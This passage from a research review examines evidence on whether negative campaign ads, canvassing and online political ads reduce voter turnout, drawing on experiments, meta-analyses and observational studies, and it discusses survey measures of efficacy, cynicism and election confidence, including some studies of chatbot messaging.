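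Kahn and Kenney's measures also have problems. They multiplied the negativity of the advertisements by campaign spending per voter, so part of their result could be due to expensive campaigns bringing people out. Campaign managers also have a motive to accuse their opponents of mudslinging. But winners' managers made slightly more of these accusations than losers' managers did, and 73% of the managers accused of being too negative admitted that mudslinging was a main theme of their own campaign, so the accusations were not just excuses for losing. Everyone in a state gets the same mudslinging score, so the evidence comes from 30 campaigns and is weaker than a sample of 2,256 people suggests.

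### An experiment in viewers' homes

Clinton and Lapinski designed their experiment to answer several objections to the laboratory studies. During the 2000 presidential campaign, they showed real advertisements to members of a national survey panel, who watched them at home on their televisions. More than 10,200 eligible voters took part, and the researchers asked them after the election whether they had voted.

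The first part ran mainly in October. Viewers saw a Democratic advertisement attacking George W. Bush, a positive advertisement for Al Gore, or both. Another 4,614 people saw neither because of a technical fault, and Clinton and Lapinski used them as the control group. People who saw only the attack advertisement were no less likely than the control group to say they were certain to vote. After adjustment for differences between the groups, people who saw only the attack advertisement or only the positive one were slightly more likely than the control group to say so.

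In the second part, about a week before the election, 1,356 people saw an attack ad from each side. They rated their likelihood of voting about 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale than a control group that saw no ad. This is a demanding test of the demobilization theory because viewers saw two attacks in a row.

After the election, 82% of those who answered said they had voted. From that baseline, Clinton and Lapinski's estimates correspond to a rise in reported turnout of about two percentage points after the single attack (95% interval roughly −1 to 5) and about one point after the pair of attacks (−2 to 4). These intervals make a five-point fall very unlikely, although one or two extra advertisements are a small addition to a presidential campaign.

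Nobody checked these answers against official records, and 29% of participants did not complete the final survey. Clinton and Lapinski argued that every group would overstate its voting to the same degree, but as explained earlier, this is not guaranteed.

In both parts, attacks had a less favourable effect on stated voting likelihood among people who followed the campaign closely, the opposite of what the mobilization theory predicts. These people had probably already chosen a candidate. But the researchers tested many such differences in effect between viewers, and found no reliable ones for voting reported after the election.

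### The average across 57 tests

The meta-analysis *The Effects of Negative Political Campaigns* (Lau, Sigelman and Rovner, 2007) combines 294 relevant results from 111 published and unpublished studies. It expresses each effect in standard deviations to allow comparison across different outcomes and scales. Negative numbers in the table mean that the outcome was lower when campaigning was more negative. The adjusted averages give larger studies more weight and allow for measurement error.

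| Outcome | Results | Unadjusted average | Adjusted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to vote | 21 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| Actual or reported voting | 36 | −0.01 | +0.03 |
| Political efficacy | 21 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Trust in government | 11 | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| Public mood | 10 | −0.15 | −0.04 |

The adjusted falls in efficacy and trust and the small rise in voting were statistically significant, but the changes in intention and mood were not. Lau and his colleagues also combined all 57 results on intention and voting and found an adjusted average of +0.02, which was not statistically different from zero.

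They considered the rise in voting too small to matter in practice. But for a group with 60% turnout, an average rise of 0.03 of a standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points, which can amount to thousands of votes. The conversion is rough because the studies used such different methods, but many campaigns in the field experiments described above would have been pleased with an effect of that size.

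The unadjusted average effect on intention to vote, −0.08, equals a drop of about four percentage points, similar to the 1994 result. This effect nearly disappears when larger studies get more weight. Small studies may exaggerate the effect because researchers are more likely to publish striking results, although Lau and his colleagues tried hard to find unpublished work. Small experiments may also show stronger effects because participants have to watch the advertisement.

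Negative campaigning was more likely to reduce participation in studies with invented candidates and more likely to increase it in studies with real ones, but this pattern disappeared after the adjustments. Negative campaigns also seemed to bring out partisans and discourage independents, but only nine studies allowed the comparison and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

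People lose efficacy and trust but keep voting, probably because the losses are too small to change turnout much. Suppose the correlation between efficacy and voting is 0.3, entirely because efficacy makes people vote. A fall of 0.04 standard deviations in efficacy would then lower turnout by 0.012 standard deviations, or about 0.6 percentage points, which other effects of the campaign could easily offset.

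Repeated exposure is more worrying, because efficacy, trust and satisfaction fell further in studies where people saw more negative advertisements. If these losses add up over several elections, experiments that end after one campaign would miss most of the damage. Lau and his colleagues warn that news coverage of the attacks may cause part of the decline, so regulating the advertisements might not prevent it.

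### Attacks on a candidate the voter has chosen

Yanna Krupnikov offered a way to reconcile these findings in *When Does Negativity Demobilize?* (2011). She argued that negative advertising lowers turnout only when the voter has already chosen a candidate and the ad attacks that candidate.

Criticism can help an undecided voter see the difference between the candidates and give her a reason to care who wins. Once she has chosen, an attack on her candidate gives her a reason to doubt her choice, while an attack on the opponent does not. Ansolabehere and Iyengar suggested that a supporter with such doubts might find it easier not to vote than to switch candidates.

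Suppose an attack on Candidate Y raises turnout by three percentage points among undecided voters and lowers it by four among people who have already chosen Y, with no effect on X's supporters. A campaign shows it to 1,000 people at a time:

| When shown | Undecided | Support X | Support Y | Change in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 600 | 200 | 200 | 18 − 8 = +10 |
| Late October | 200 | 400 | 400 | 6 − 16 = −10 |

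The same attack ad raises turnout when it runs in September and lowers it when it runs in late October. A researcher who combined the two months would find no effect on turnout, even though 24 of Y's supporters had stayed home.

Krupnikov found support for the theory in data from the 2004 presidential campaign and from elections between 1976 and 2000. In a later article, *How Negativity Can Increase and Decrease Voter Turnout*, she used surveys and experiments to show that negativity can mobilize voters at some times and demobilize them at others. The survey evidence is limited because the timing of voters' decisions was not randomly assigned. People who decide early tend to be more interested in politics than people who decide late, so a difference in turnout between them may have causes other than the timing of the advertisements.

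Clinton and Lapinski's experiment indirectly tests Krupnikov's theory. One group saw an attack from each side a week before the election, so everyone in it who had already chosen Bush or Gore saw an attack on their own candidate. Both of Krupnikov's conditions therefore held for many of these viewers, but the group became no less likely to vote on average. This counts somewhat against her theory, although each viewer also saw an attack on the opponent, which may have cancelled out the discouragement. A clearer test would show committed voters only the attack on their own candidate.

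Lin and colleagues' American experiment came closer to testing attacks, and it also found no average fall in willingness to vote. But the language model could argue by praising its own candidate, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of attacks.

### Tests during real campaigns

Arceneaux and Nickerson (2005), in *Two Field Experiments Testing Negative Campaign Tactics*, combined random assignment with validated turnout. Before the 2004 election, they worked with a group phoning young undecided voters in Minnesota and randomly assigned 6,206 people to positive or negative calls about an issue they cared about. The positive calls described Democratic proposals, and the negative ones criticized the Bush administration's record.

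Turnout was 0.6 percentage points higher in the negative group, with a 95% interval from about −1.9 to 3.1. Negative calls are therefore unlikely to have lowered turnout by more than about two points compared with positive calls. The experiment had no group without calls, so it can't show whether either kind changed turnout.

The second experiment, in Los Angeles, did have an untreated control group. Canvassers campaigned for two ballot measures, one to soften California's "three strikes" sentencing law and one to make large companies pay for employees' health insurance. The researchers assigned 24,638 people to negative messages, 29,694 to positive ones and 9,022 to no visit.

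Turnout was an estimated 1.2 points lower in the negative group than in the control group, where it was about 75%. The difference was not statistically significant, with an interval from about −4 to 2 points. Canvassers reached only 27.8% of the people assigned to a message, so a true intention-to-treat effect of −1.2 points would mean a fall of about four points among those they reached. The experiment found no clear evidence that negative messages reduced turnout, but it could easily have missed a substantial effect among the people who heard them.

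Both results are also compatible with Krupnikov's theory. The Minnesota voters were undecided when the group first identified them, and the Los Angeles messages were about policies, not a candidate the listener had chosen. Arceneaux and Nickerson describe their scripts as typical campaign criticism and say that harsher personal attacks might have a different effect. They also tested only one or two contacts per voter, whereas a real campaign might repeat its attacks for months.

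Spenkuch and Toniatti (2015) studied advertising on a much larger scale by comparing neighbouring counties in the 2004 and 2008 presidential campaigns. Because of federal television rules, people on either side of a county border can see very different numbers of advertisements. The campaigns did not choose these borders, and people who live near them are often similar, so the comparison resembles an experiment even though nobody assigned the advertisements at random.

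The total amount of television advertising had almost no effect on turnout, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even moderate effects. Candidates who advertised more did gain a larger share of the vote. The advertisements could have converted voters, or they could have brought out one side's supporters while the other side's stayed home. Spenkuch and Toniatti's further analysis suggests that they influenced elections mainly by changing who voted.

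Their measure combines positive and negative advertisements, so it can't show what would happen if a campaign changed its tone but not its budget. Still, their findings make it hard to believe that television advertising as a whole, much of it negative in those years, was keeping large numbers of Americans from voting.

### Choosing the measurements

A researcher who asked only about intentions would have been more likely to find that negative ads reduce turnout than one who measured votes. In Lau and colleagues' results, both averages for intention are negative, while the adjusted average for voting is positive. Presumably some people recover from an attack before election day, and others vote anyway. Intention is still worth recording alongside votes, because together they can show that a message discouraged people at first but the effect faded.

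The dispute also gives a practical reason to choose subgroups in advance. Suppose an attack lowers turnout by six points among the target's supporters, who are a third of the sample, and has no effect on anyone else. Overall turnout then falls by two points. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting a two-point drop takes about nine times as many people as detecting a six-point drop. Studying only the target's supporters means recruiting three people to find each one, but that still takes only a third as many recruits as the overall comparison.

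Researchers need to record whom each message criticizes, because a score for tone treats an attack on candidate X and an equally harsh attack on candidate Y as the same, though a supporter of X may react to them in opposite ways. Kahn and Kenney's results suggest also recording whether the criticism is relevant and how harsh it is. In a conversation with a chatbot, all three can change from one reply to the next, so a single label for the whole conversation could hide the part that discouraged the voter.

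To test whether the timing of an attack matters, researchers need to record, before people see it, which candidate each person prefers, how settled that choice is, and how long remains until the election. If they ask only afterwards, they can't tell a voter who was undecided all along from one who gave up on her candidate because of the attack. *Who Turns Out When Campaigns Turn Negative?*, an April 2026 conference paper, studies attacks in the 2025 race for governor of Virginia, using a control group and separating partisans from independents. Its hypothesis is that attacks from the other party bring partisans out to vote but keep independents at home.

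## What do studies of online campaigns show about demobilization?

Online platforms choose ads separately for each user, so a campaign can withhold its ads from a random group of voters and check afterwards who voted. This is much harder with television, because viewers in the same area mostly see the same ads. The largest experiment of this kind found no effect on average turnout, but some evidence that the ads slightly reduced turnout among likely supporters of the candidate they attacked. A recent observational study of ads that discouraged voting found a much larger fall in turnout, though bias probably explains most of it.

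### Eight months of ads against Trump

In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) studied an $8.9 million advertising campaign before the 2020 presidential election. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit, ran 536 different ads on Facebook, Instagram and the advertising network Outbrain in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Most of the early ads attacked Donald Trump, and later ones also praised Joe Biden. Many of the ads were news articles that Acronym paid to promote.

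Acronym wanted to reach moderate voters who paid little attention to politics. Statistical models scored each registered voter from 0 to 100 on how likely they were to support Trump and on how likely they were to vote. Acronym chose people who scored between 30 and 70 for Trump support and between 20 and 80 for voting. It withheld all its ads from a randomly chosen control group. After the election, the researchers looked up whether 1,711,547 people in the treatment group and 287,735 in the control group had voted.

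Facebook matched about 60% of the treatment group to user accounts, and the average matched person received 754 ads over the eight months. Many of these ads probably got little attention. About half the videos played for at least two seconds while mostly on screen, and people clicked on about 1% of the promoted news ads.

The intention-to-treat effect on turnout was −0.06 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Aggarwal and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is smaller than a chosen limit. The average effect passed with a limit of a third of a percentage point in either direction (p = 0.013).

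But this average combines people who might react to an attack on Trump in opposite ways. The results look different when the voters are in four groups by their score for Trump support:

| Trump support score | People | Effect on turnout (points) | Standard error | Equivalent change in votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30–40 | 522,918 | +0.4 | 0.2 | +2,100 |
| 40–50 | 485,371 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1,000 |
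| 50–60 | 478,333 | −0.1 | 0.3 | −500 |
| 60–70 | 512,660 | −0.3 | 0.3 | −1,500 |
| Everyone | 1,999,282 | −0.06 | 0.12 | −1,200 |

The last column is each effect multiplied by the number of people in the group. The gains and losses mostly cancel out, and their sum differs slightly from the bottom row because of rounding. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among the people most likely to favour Biden and fell by 0.3 among those most likely to favour Trump. The difference between these two effects is 0.7 points (p = 0.036), with a 95% interval from 0 to 1.4.

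Dividing by the 60% match rate gives a rise of about 0.7 points among the Biden leaners the ads reached and a fall of about 0.5 points among the Trump leaners they reached. These figures are rough because Facebook matched some people to the wrong accounts.

The equivalence test says nothing about such differences, because it covers only the average effect.

### How firm is the difference between the groups?

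The fall among Trump leaners is not statistically significant by itself. Its 95% interval runs from about −0.9 to 0.3 points, so the ads may not have demobilized anyone. There is stronger evidence that the two groups responded differently, but that could also happen if the ads only mobilized Biden leaners.

A p-value of 0.036 is also weaker evidence when researchers make several comparisons. Aggarwal and colleagues looked for differences in the ads' effect by age, race, gender, party registration, the closeness of the state's 2016 result and Trump support. If the ads affected everyone equally, six independent comparisons would still have about a 26% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. A simple correction for six comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008.

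The researchers originally planned to compare people by party registration but had no registration data for 72% of the sample. They switched to the Trump support score in December 2020, after seeing data on early voting but before seeing final turnout. The timing matters because the difference was largest in early voting, at 1.0 point in Biden's favour. Voting in person on election day shifted by 0.3 points in Trump's favour, which reduced the overall difference to 0.7. Some of the early difference may therefore reflect changes in when people voted, and the early data alone would have overstated the effect on turnout.

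Acronym had also failed to save the full list of people in the treatment group, though it had saved the control group list. An employee happened to have kept a list that covered only some of the voters aged 18 to 55, and the researchers analyzed that subset. Its treatment and control groups were similar on 19 of 21 characteristics measured before the campaign. One exception was the share of people with Trump scores of 60 to 70, which was 0.3 points lower in the treatment group. With 21 comparisons, an imbalance of this size could easily arise by chance.

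The result is still worth taking seriously because it is in the direction that theories of negative advertising predict, and the difference is 0.7 or 0.8 points in three versions of the statistical model. The evidence suggests a small effect, but researchers would have to repeat the test in another large campaign to establish it.

### Turnout without preference

Aggarwal and colleagues give two explanations for the fall in turnout among Trump leaners. The ads may have lowered some people's opinion of Trump so much that they no longer wanted to vote for him, which would be a change of preference that led to abstention. Or people may have thought as well of Trump as before but felt less enthusiastic about voting, which would be demobilization without a change of preference. The researchers think either or both could have happened, but can't tell which because official records don't show whom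 anyone voted for.

Turnout records can also miss a much larger change. Suppose 1,000 people favour Trump and 600 of them would normally vote for him. Each row of the table describes something an advertising campaign might do:

| What the ads do | Trump votes | Biden votes | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 600 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Three voters lose enthusiasm and stay home | 597 | 0 | 59.7% |
| Three voters stop preferring Trump and stay home | 597 | 0 | 59.7% |
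| Three voters stay home and 20 switch to Biden | 577 | 20 | 59.7% |

Turnout is the same in the last three rows, but Trump's lead falls by three votes in two of them and by 43 in the other, so turnout alone would not reveal the 20 people who switched. Most AI persuasion studies would detect those switches but miss the three people who lost enthusiasm and stayed home.

The Trump support scores don't solve this problem, because they are predictions made before the campaign. Some people with a score of 65 preferred Biden, and some of those people could be among the extra abstainers in that group.

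According to the analysis plan in the supplement to *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, many of the ads lowered approval of Trump when Acronym tested them, and three of Acronym's surveys during the campaign also found cumulative effects in the intended direction. So the ads probably changed some preferences, but these average results don't show that the people who changed their minds were the ones who stayed home.

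To find out, researchers could survey both groups about their preferences before and after the campaign, then match the answers to the voter file. They could also randomly assign whole precincts, since election offices publish turnout and vote totals by precinct. That avoids surveys but makes the estimates less precise. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 Florida experiment that used this method. It estimated an effect of −0.4 votes per 1,000 ads, with a standard error of 8, so the ads could have won or lost many votes without the researchers detecting it.

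### Taking political ads away

In their own experiment, also published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026, Allcott and colleagues took the opposite approach to Acronym's. Working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, they replaced the political ads in some volunteers' feeds with other ads for the last six weeks of the 2020 campaign. The study included 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. For one group of Facebook users, they removed only the ads that advertisers had targeted with their own data, such as lists of supporters.

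The researchers measured both preference and participation. They asked people whether they had voted and for whom, and checked turnout against official records. They found no statistically significant effect on turnout, opinion of Trump, campaign contributions or an index of six political activities that included attending protests and signing petitions.

For Facebook, one measure of turnout gave a positive estimate and the other a negative one. Self-reported turnout was an estimated 1.2 percentage points higher among people who saw political ads than among those who saw none (95% interval −0.2 to 2.7). Using official records, Allcott and colleagues estimate that turnout was 0.9 points lower among those who saw the ads (−3.2 to 1.3). Both results are compatible with no effect. The survey answers alone would make a fall of more than 0.2 points seem unlikely, but the official records are compatible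 with a fall of up to 3.2 points.

If the ads were discouraging people from voting, turnout should have fallen most among people who saw many of them. But among Facebook users the researchers expected to see more political ads than average, validated turnout was 1.8 percentage points higher with the ads than without them (standard error 1.2). This is weak evidence of mobilization, but it makes the estimated fall in the whole sample seem more likely to be due to chance.

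The experiment is a poor test of attacks on a voter's own candidate, because people mostly saw ads from their own side. By one measure, 92% of the presidential ads that Democrats saw on Facebook favoured the Democrats. Almost half of all the presidential ads asked for donations, and only about a quarter aimed to persuade. Removing the ads therefore mainly shows what happens when people stop hearing from the party they already support.

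The participants were also unusually willing to take part in a study. Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users, and about one in 400 were in the main analysis. In the Facebook control group, 83% of those who completed the final survey had voted in 2016. Turnout among the voters Acronym targeted was only about 55% in 2020, so more of them were near the point where a message might change whether they voted.

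Allcott and colleagues also compare their results with five earlier experiments on online ads in the United States, Germany and Mexico, which mostly found no effect on turnout. The average number of ads each person received in those experiments ranged from about one to 36. The pollster Mark Mellman has criticized tests of this size, comparing them to measuring the health effects of a single potato chip. His criticism applies less to the 2020 removal experiment, where the average Facebook user in the control group received 132 political ads, and hardly at all to Acronym's campaign.

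### Ads that discouraged voting

Neither of the 2020 experiments tested messages that tell people not to vote. Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, studied such ads from the 2016 presidential election. In one ad, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian disinformation operation, posed as an African American group and urged Black voters to boycott the election. The agency targeted the ad using interests such as "Martin Luther King, Jr."

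About 13,500 people installed a browser extension that recorded the Facebook ads they saw during the six weeks before the election, and 10,441 of them completed a survey. The companies that ran the panel and the voter database matched participants to official turnout records. The researchers classified 59,771 ads as voter suppression, all from sponsors that had not reported their campaigning to federal authorities.

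The researchers included four types of ads: calls for a boycott, false information about voting, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate from the viewer's own side. Not all of these told people to stay home. A third-party ad, for example, could take a vote from a major candidate without reducing turnout.

People who saw at least one of the ads differed from those who saw none, so Kim and colleagues used entropy balancing. This method gives each unexposed person a weight so that the two groups have the same average characteristics. For example, if 30% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people were non-white, each non-white person in the unexposed group would count 1.5 times and everyone else in that group 0.875 times. The researchers balanced 35 characteristics, including past voting, race, income, education, party and candidate preference.

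After balancing, 65.89% of the exposed group had voted, compared with 67.75% of the unexposed group, a difference of 1.86 points (95% interval about 0.5 to 3.2). The difference was 5.7 points when the researchers compared only people who were identical on all 35 characteristics, but this comparison left out everyone without an exact match.

The differences were larger among the groups that received the most ads:

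- In battleground states, turnout was 5.8 points lower among people who saw the ads.
- Among non-white voters in those states, it was 7.5 points lower.
- Among non-white voters in counties where most people were not white, it was 15 points lower.
- Among non-white voters in such counties within battleground states, it was 17.3 points lower.

Some of these groups were small and their estimates imprecise. Kim and colleagues also report a gap of 14.2 points and list it among the key findings in their media brief. The gap is between exposed non-white voters in the targeted counties and unexposed white voters in mostly white counties outside the battleground states. It can't be read as the effect of the ads, because it includes differences in turnout between races and places.

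Kim and colleagues say the overall difference amounts to 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That is 1.86% of about 253 million, roughly the whole adult population, so the calculation seems to assume that every adult saw the ads. If 40% of adults had seen them, the same difference would amount to about 1.9 million votes.

### Why the exposed group might have voted less anyway

Kim and colleagues are only partly right to argue that, because people don't choose which ads they see, exposure does not depend on self-selection. Advertisers choose their audience using what people have read, liked and clicked on, and people who spend more time on Facebook have more chances to see any ad. An advertiser trying to discourage Democrats would also look for those already unhappy with Hillary Clinton, and many of them might have stayed home without seeing an ad.

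Balancing can correct only for characteristics that the researchers measured. Suppose 20% of the exposed group and 10% of the unexposed group had become disillusioned with politics, and the researchers did not measure this. If disillusioned people vote at a rate of 50% and everyone else at 69%, turnout would be 1.9 points lower in the exposed group (65.2% versus 67.1%) even if the ads had no effect.

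The researchers made several checks for hidden differences of this kind. A sensitivity analysis suggested that an unmeasured characteristic was unlikely to explain the result. They also used 2012 turnout as a placebo test, since ads from 2016 can't have affected an earlier election, and found little sign of a spurious effect. This is evidence against long-standing differences between the groups, unless the balancing had already made their 2012 turnout equal. The test also can't detect a reason for staying home that was new in 2016, such as disliking both Clinton and Trump.

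The choice of comparison group is a bigger problem. The unexposed group included people who saw other political ads and people who saw none, who are the closest thing in the study to a neutral control. Exposed people voted somewhat less than those who saw other political ads, but their turnout did not differ significantly from that of either group. Kim and colleagues found that ordinary political ads were associated with higher turnout, so part of the 1.86 points may come from mobilization in the unexposed group. The separate comparisons use fewer people and could miss a real effect, but they make the main result look less secure.

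The turnout data are incomplete too. The researchers couldn't match everyone to the voter file, so they used a statistical model to estimate whether the rest voted.

### Message type or bias?

The table compares the three studies. For the removal experiment, it compares the validated turnout of Facebook users who saw political ads with that of users who saw none.

| | Acronym's campaign | Removal experiment | Voter suppression ads |
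|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 2020 | 2020 | 2016 |
| Who decided which people saw the ads | Chance | Chance | Advertisers and Facebook |
| Main content | Attacks on Trump | Ads from the viewer's own side | Boycotts, false information, third parties, attacks on the viewer's side |
| Average number of ads | 754 per matched person | 132 per person | About 6 per participant |
| Difference in turnout (points) | −0.06 | −0.9 | −1.9 |
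| 95% interval | −0.30 to 0.17 | −3.2 to 1.3 | −3.2 to −0.5 |

The simplest reason to think message type matters is that a boycott appeal is a direct request to abstain, which is the behavior the researchers measured. Acronym wanted to change opinions of Trump, and any abstention was a by-product. The Internet Research Agency also pretended to belong to its target community, which may have made its appeals more convincing than an ordinary attack ad. Kim and colleagues are right that a population-wide average can hide a large effect on a small target group, as the opposite changes in Acronym's experiment illustrate.

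The number of ads, however, would suggest a smaller effect in Kim and colleagues' study than in Acronym's campaign. Their extension captured an average of about six voter suppression ads per participant. If only a quarter of the participants saw any, those people saw about 23 each, or 3% of the number that Acronym's matched voters received. Yet the estimated fall in turnout was almost four times as large as the 0.5-point fall among the Trump leaners Acronym reached. The extension probably missed ads on phones, but the true number would have to be many times higher to match Acronym's.

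The estimates for the targeted groups are also very large compared with those from randomized experiments. A mailing that threatened to tell people's neighbours whether they had voted raised turnout by 8.1 points in a quiet Michigan primary. If ads that people could scroll past lowered turnout by 17.3 points in a presidential election, their effect would be more than twice as large. It seems more likely that the advertisers found people who were already unlikely to vote.

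The messages in the two studies also overlap more than you might expect from the word "suppression". Attacks on the viewer's own candidate were one of Kim and colleagues' four types of message, and Acronym showed many such ads to Trump leaners. Comparing turnout across the four types would help to show whether the message or the targeting explains the difference. The message would be a more plausible cause if turnout were much lower after boycott appeals than after third-party ads aimed at similar people. If the difference were the same for all four types, targeting would be a better explanation.

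Bias therefore seems likely to explain most of the difference between the two studies, though a direct appeal could still have a larger effect than an attack ad. Aggarwal and colleagues similarly think that Russia's reported $150,000 of Facebook advertising in 2016 could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to affect the result. Their experiment doesn't show how well boycott appeals work, since Acronym didn't run any.

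Platforms can randomize which users see messages directly about voting. On election day in 2012, Facebook showed some users a banner with a reminder to vote, a link to find their polling place and the names of friends who had already voted, according to *Social influence and political mobilization*. A control group saw no banner.

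## How can apathy, cynicism and abstention be measured?

Official records show whether people voted but not why some didn't, and researchers can't consult them until after an election. Researchers need to measure other outcomes to get an answer sooner or to learn whether a message left people apathetic or cynical. The table ranks the main ones from the weakest evidence about voting to the strongest.

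| Outcome | What it can detect | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude scales | Changes in efficacy, cynicism, interest or confidence | Seconds per question | The attitude may have little effect on voting |
| Stated voting likelihood | Discouragement soon after a message | One question | People often predict their own voting badly |
| Vote choice with a "would not vote" option | Whether lost supporters switch sides or drop out | One question | Many people who say they won't vote do |
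| Small costly acts | Willingness to spend time or money | A few minutes, a working link or a bonus | Often rare, and may not resemble voting |
| Validated turnout | Voting itself | An election, personal details and a large sample | No information about reasons or vote choice |

Even a study with official records needs some of the weaker measures. If turnout falls, only questions about attitudes can show whether people became indifferent, disgusted or convinced that their votes were futile.

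### Sample questions

Political scientists divide efficacy into two parts. Internal efficacy is a person's belief that she can understand and take part in politics. External efficacy is her belief that politicians and institutions respond to citizens. The efficacy statements below come from *An English-language adaptation and validation of the Political Efficacy Short Scale (PESS)* (Groskurth, Nießen and colleagues, 2021). The questions on interest and elections paraphrase those in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026). The cynicism questions paraphrase an older American series on trust in government, which *The Skeptical American* (Cook and Gronke, 2004) discusses.

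| Attitude | Sample items | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Internal efficacy | "I am good at understanding and assessing important political issues." "I have the confidence to take active part in a discussion about political issues." | 1 (does not apply at all) to 5 (applies completely), averaged |
| External efficacy | "Politicians strive to keep in close touch with the people." "Politicians care about what ordinary people think." | Same |
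| Political interest | How much of the time do you follow politics? | 1 (hardly at all), 2 (only now and then), 3 (some of the time), 4 (most of the time) |
| Cynicism | How often can you trust the government to do what is right? How much money does it waste? | For example, one point each for "only some of the time" and "a lot" |
| Confidence in elections | How confident are you in an accurate count of your own ballot? Of ballots in your county? Of ballots across the country? | 0 (none) to 10 (total), each scored separately |

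All four efficacy statements take less than 30 seconds to answer. Among 468 people in Britain, the internal pair had a reliability of 0.88 and the external pair 0.84, on a scale where 1 would mean no measurement error. When 111 of them answered again about four weeks later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.83 for internal efficacy and 0.68 for external.

Adjusting for people's first answers, as in studies of opinion, leaves 31% of the variance in internal efficacy unexplained, but 54% in external efficacy. Over a similar interval, a researcher would therefore need about 1.7 times as many people to detect a shift in external efficacy as to detect one of the same size, in standard deviations, in internal efficacy.

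None of the four statements is about whether voting matters. Someone who learns that one party is certain to win her state may decide that her vote is futile, yet give the same answers about her own competence and about politicians. To detect this, researchers could add a statement such as "My vote could make a difference in this election."

The interest question has a similar limitation in a short experiment because it concerns a habit, and habits don't change during a ten-minute chat. Asking how much a person cares who wins the next election would be more likely to detect a message's effect. Researchers also can't calculate internal consistency for a single question, so they can only check its reliability by asking it again later.

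### AI messages and confidence in elections

Linegar and colleagues used the election-confidence questions to test whether AI could protect people against false rumours. In the 12 days before the 2024 presidential election, they surveyed 5,432 registered American voters. The treatment group got material written by OpenAI's GPT-4o that rebutted claims about voter fraud or faulty voter rolls. The control group got AI material on making a plan to vote and on the voting rights of people with felony convictions. Nearly nine in ten participants were assigned to a chatbot and the rest to an article. Everyone then read two published articles that contained the rumours.

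Confidence in the national count was 0.16 points higher in the treatment group than in the control group, on the scale from 0 to 10 (95% interval about 0.09 to 0.24). Confidence in the count of people's own ballots was 0.07 points higher and confidence in their county's count was 0.04 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Asking about all three makes sense because a voter who suspects fraud in another state may be quite sure that her own ballot will be counted, and her confidence in her own ballot probably matters more to her decision to vote.

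About a week after the election, the gain in national confidence had shrunk to 0.08 points and was no longer statistically significant. Before the election, Democrats had rated their confidence at 8.4 on average and Republicans at 5.8. After Trump's victory, Republicans' confidence rose by about one point relative to Democrats', roughly six times the original effect of the AI material. A researcher without a control group could easily have mistaken this winner effect for the influence of a chatbot.

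The published outcomes do not include turnout, and the control material would be a poor choice for a study that did. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, getting people to make a concrete plan was one of the more effective ways to get them to act. A control chat about voting plans might therefore raise turnout, which would make an ordinary political chat appear to lower it.

### Angry voters and contented non-voters

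A person can be cynical without being apathetic. *Defining Political Trust and Cynicism* (Adriaansen and Tiemeijer, 2011) quotes an earlier writer's description of the cynic as someone who "is not politically indifferent" but keenly aware of politics. A cynic may vote because she thinks the people in office are corrupt, while someone who trusts all the candidates and would be happy with any of them may not vote.

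Averaging apathy and cynicism into one "disengagement" score can hide changes in both. Suppose a chatbot reassures people that the country is in good hands. On five-point scales, their average apathy rises from 2 to 3 and their average cynicism falls from 3 to 2. The combined score stays at 2.5, even though people have become less interested in the election.

The evidence that cynical people participate less is weak. Rijkhoff (2015), in *FALSE ALARM!*, built a cynicism scale with six dimensions, including the beliefs that politicians are immoral, incompetent and out of touch. Cynicism was mostly unrelated to participation across several samples and several kinds of participation, and where the two were related, more cynical people participated more. *Political cynicism in the digital era*, a 2026 meta-analysis of 32 studies, also found a weak and inconsistent association with participation,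 which varied by region and type of sample. It found that negative, extremist or misleading content was consistently associated with higher cynicism, whereas general exposure to political media was not. A language model could therefore make people more cynical without visibly affecting turnout.

Cynicism and disengagement sometimes go together. *The Young and Cynical*, a study of Dutch youth, found that the cynics were disgusted with politics and knew less about it than others. Measuring the two separately lets researchers tell whether a message changes one or both.

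Researchers also disagree about whether cynicism is anything more than strong distrust. Adriaansen and Tiemeijer treat trust and cynicism as opposite ends of one scale, while Rijkhoff's analysis found them related but distinct. *Political Cynicism* tested revised questions on online workers and students and produced a reliable scale, but cynicism was hard to separate from distrust and alienation. High reliability can't settle the disagreement, because a scale labelled "cynicism" can consistently measure distrust.

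People distrust government for different reasons, so the wording of survey questions matters. Adriaansen and Tiemeijer surveyed 436 Dutch adults in 2009, of whom 61% distrusted the government. Of those who distrusted it, 56% said that it didn't know what was important to people, 47% that it broke its promises, 31% that it cared only about its own interests, and 10% that it was dishonest (they could choose several reasons). A general trust question would class all of them as distrustful, but many were complaining about competence. Calling them all cynics would exaggerate how many people believe that politicians are dishonest or self-serving.

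### When distrust is warranted

Even on the older American trust questions, the answers counted as cynical are hardly extreme, an objection that Cook and Gronke repeat from the political scientist Jack Citrin. Someone can believe that the government wastes a lot of money and still think it basically honest. Cook and Gronke suggest that low trust often reflects scepticism, an unwillingness to give the authorities the benefit of the doubt.

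A language model can lower trust by giving true information. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about her mayor, and it correctly tells her that a court has convicted him of taking bribes. Her trust in him should fall. If she then skips the mayoral election, the chat has demobilized her under the definitions used here. A model that concealed the conviction might do better on a test of trust and turnout, but it would be a worse source of information.

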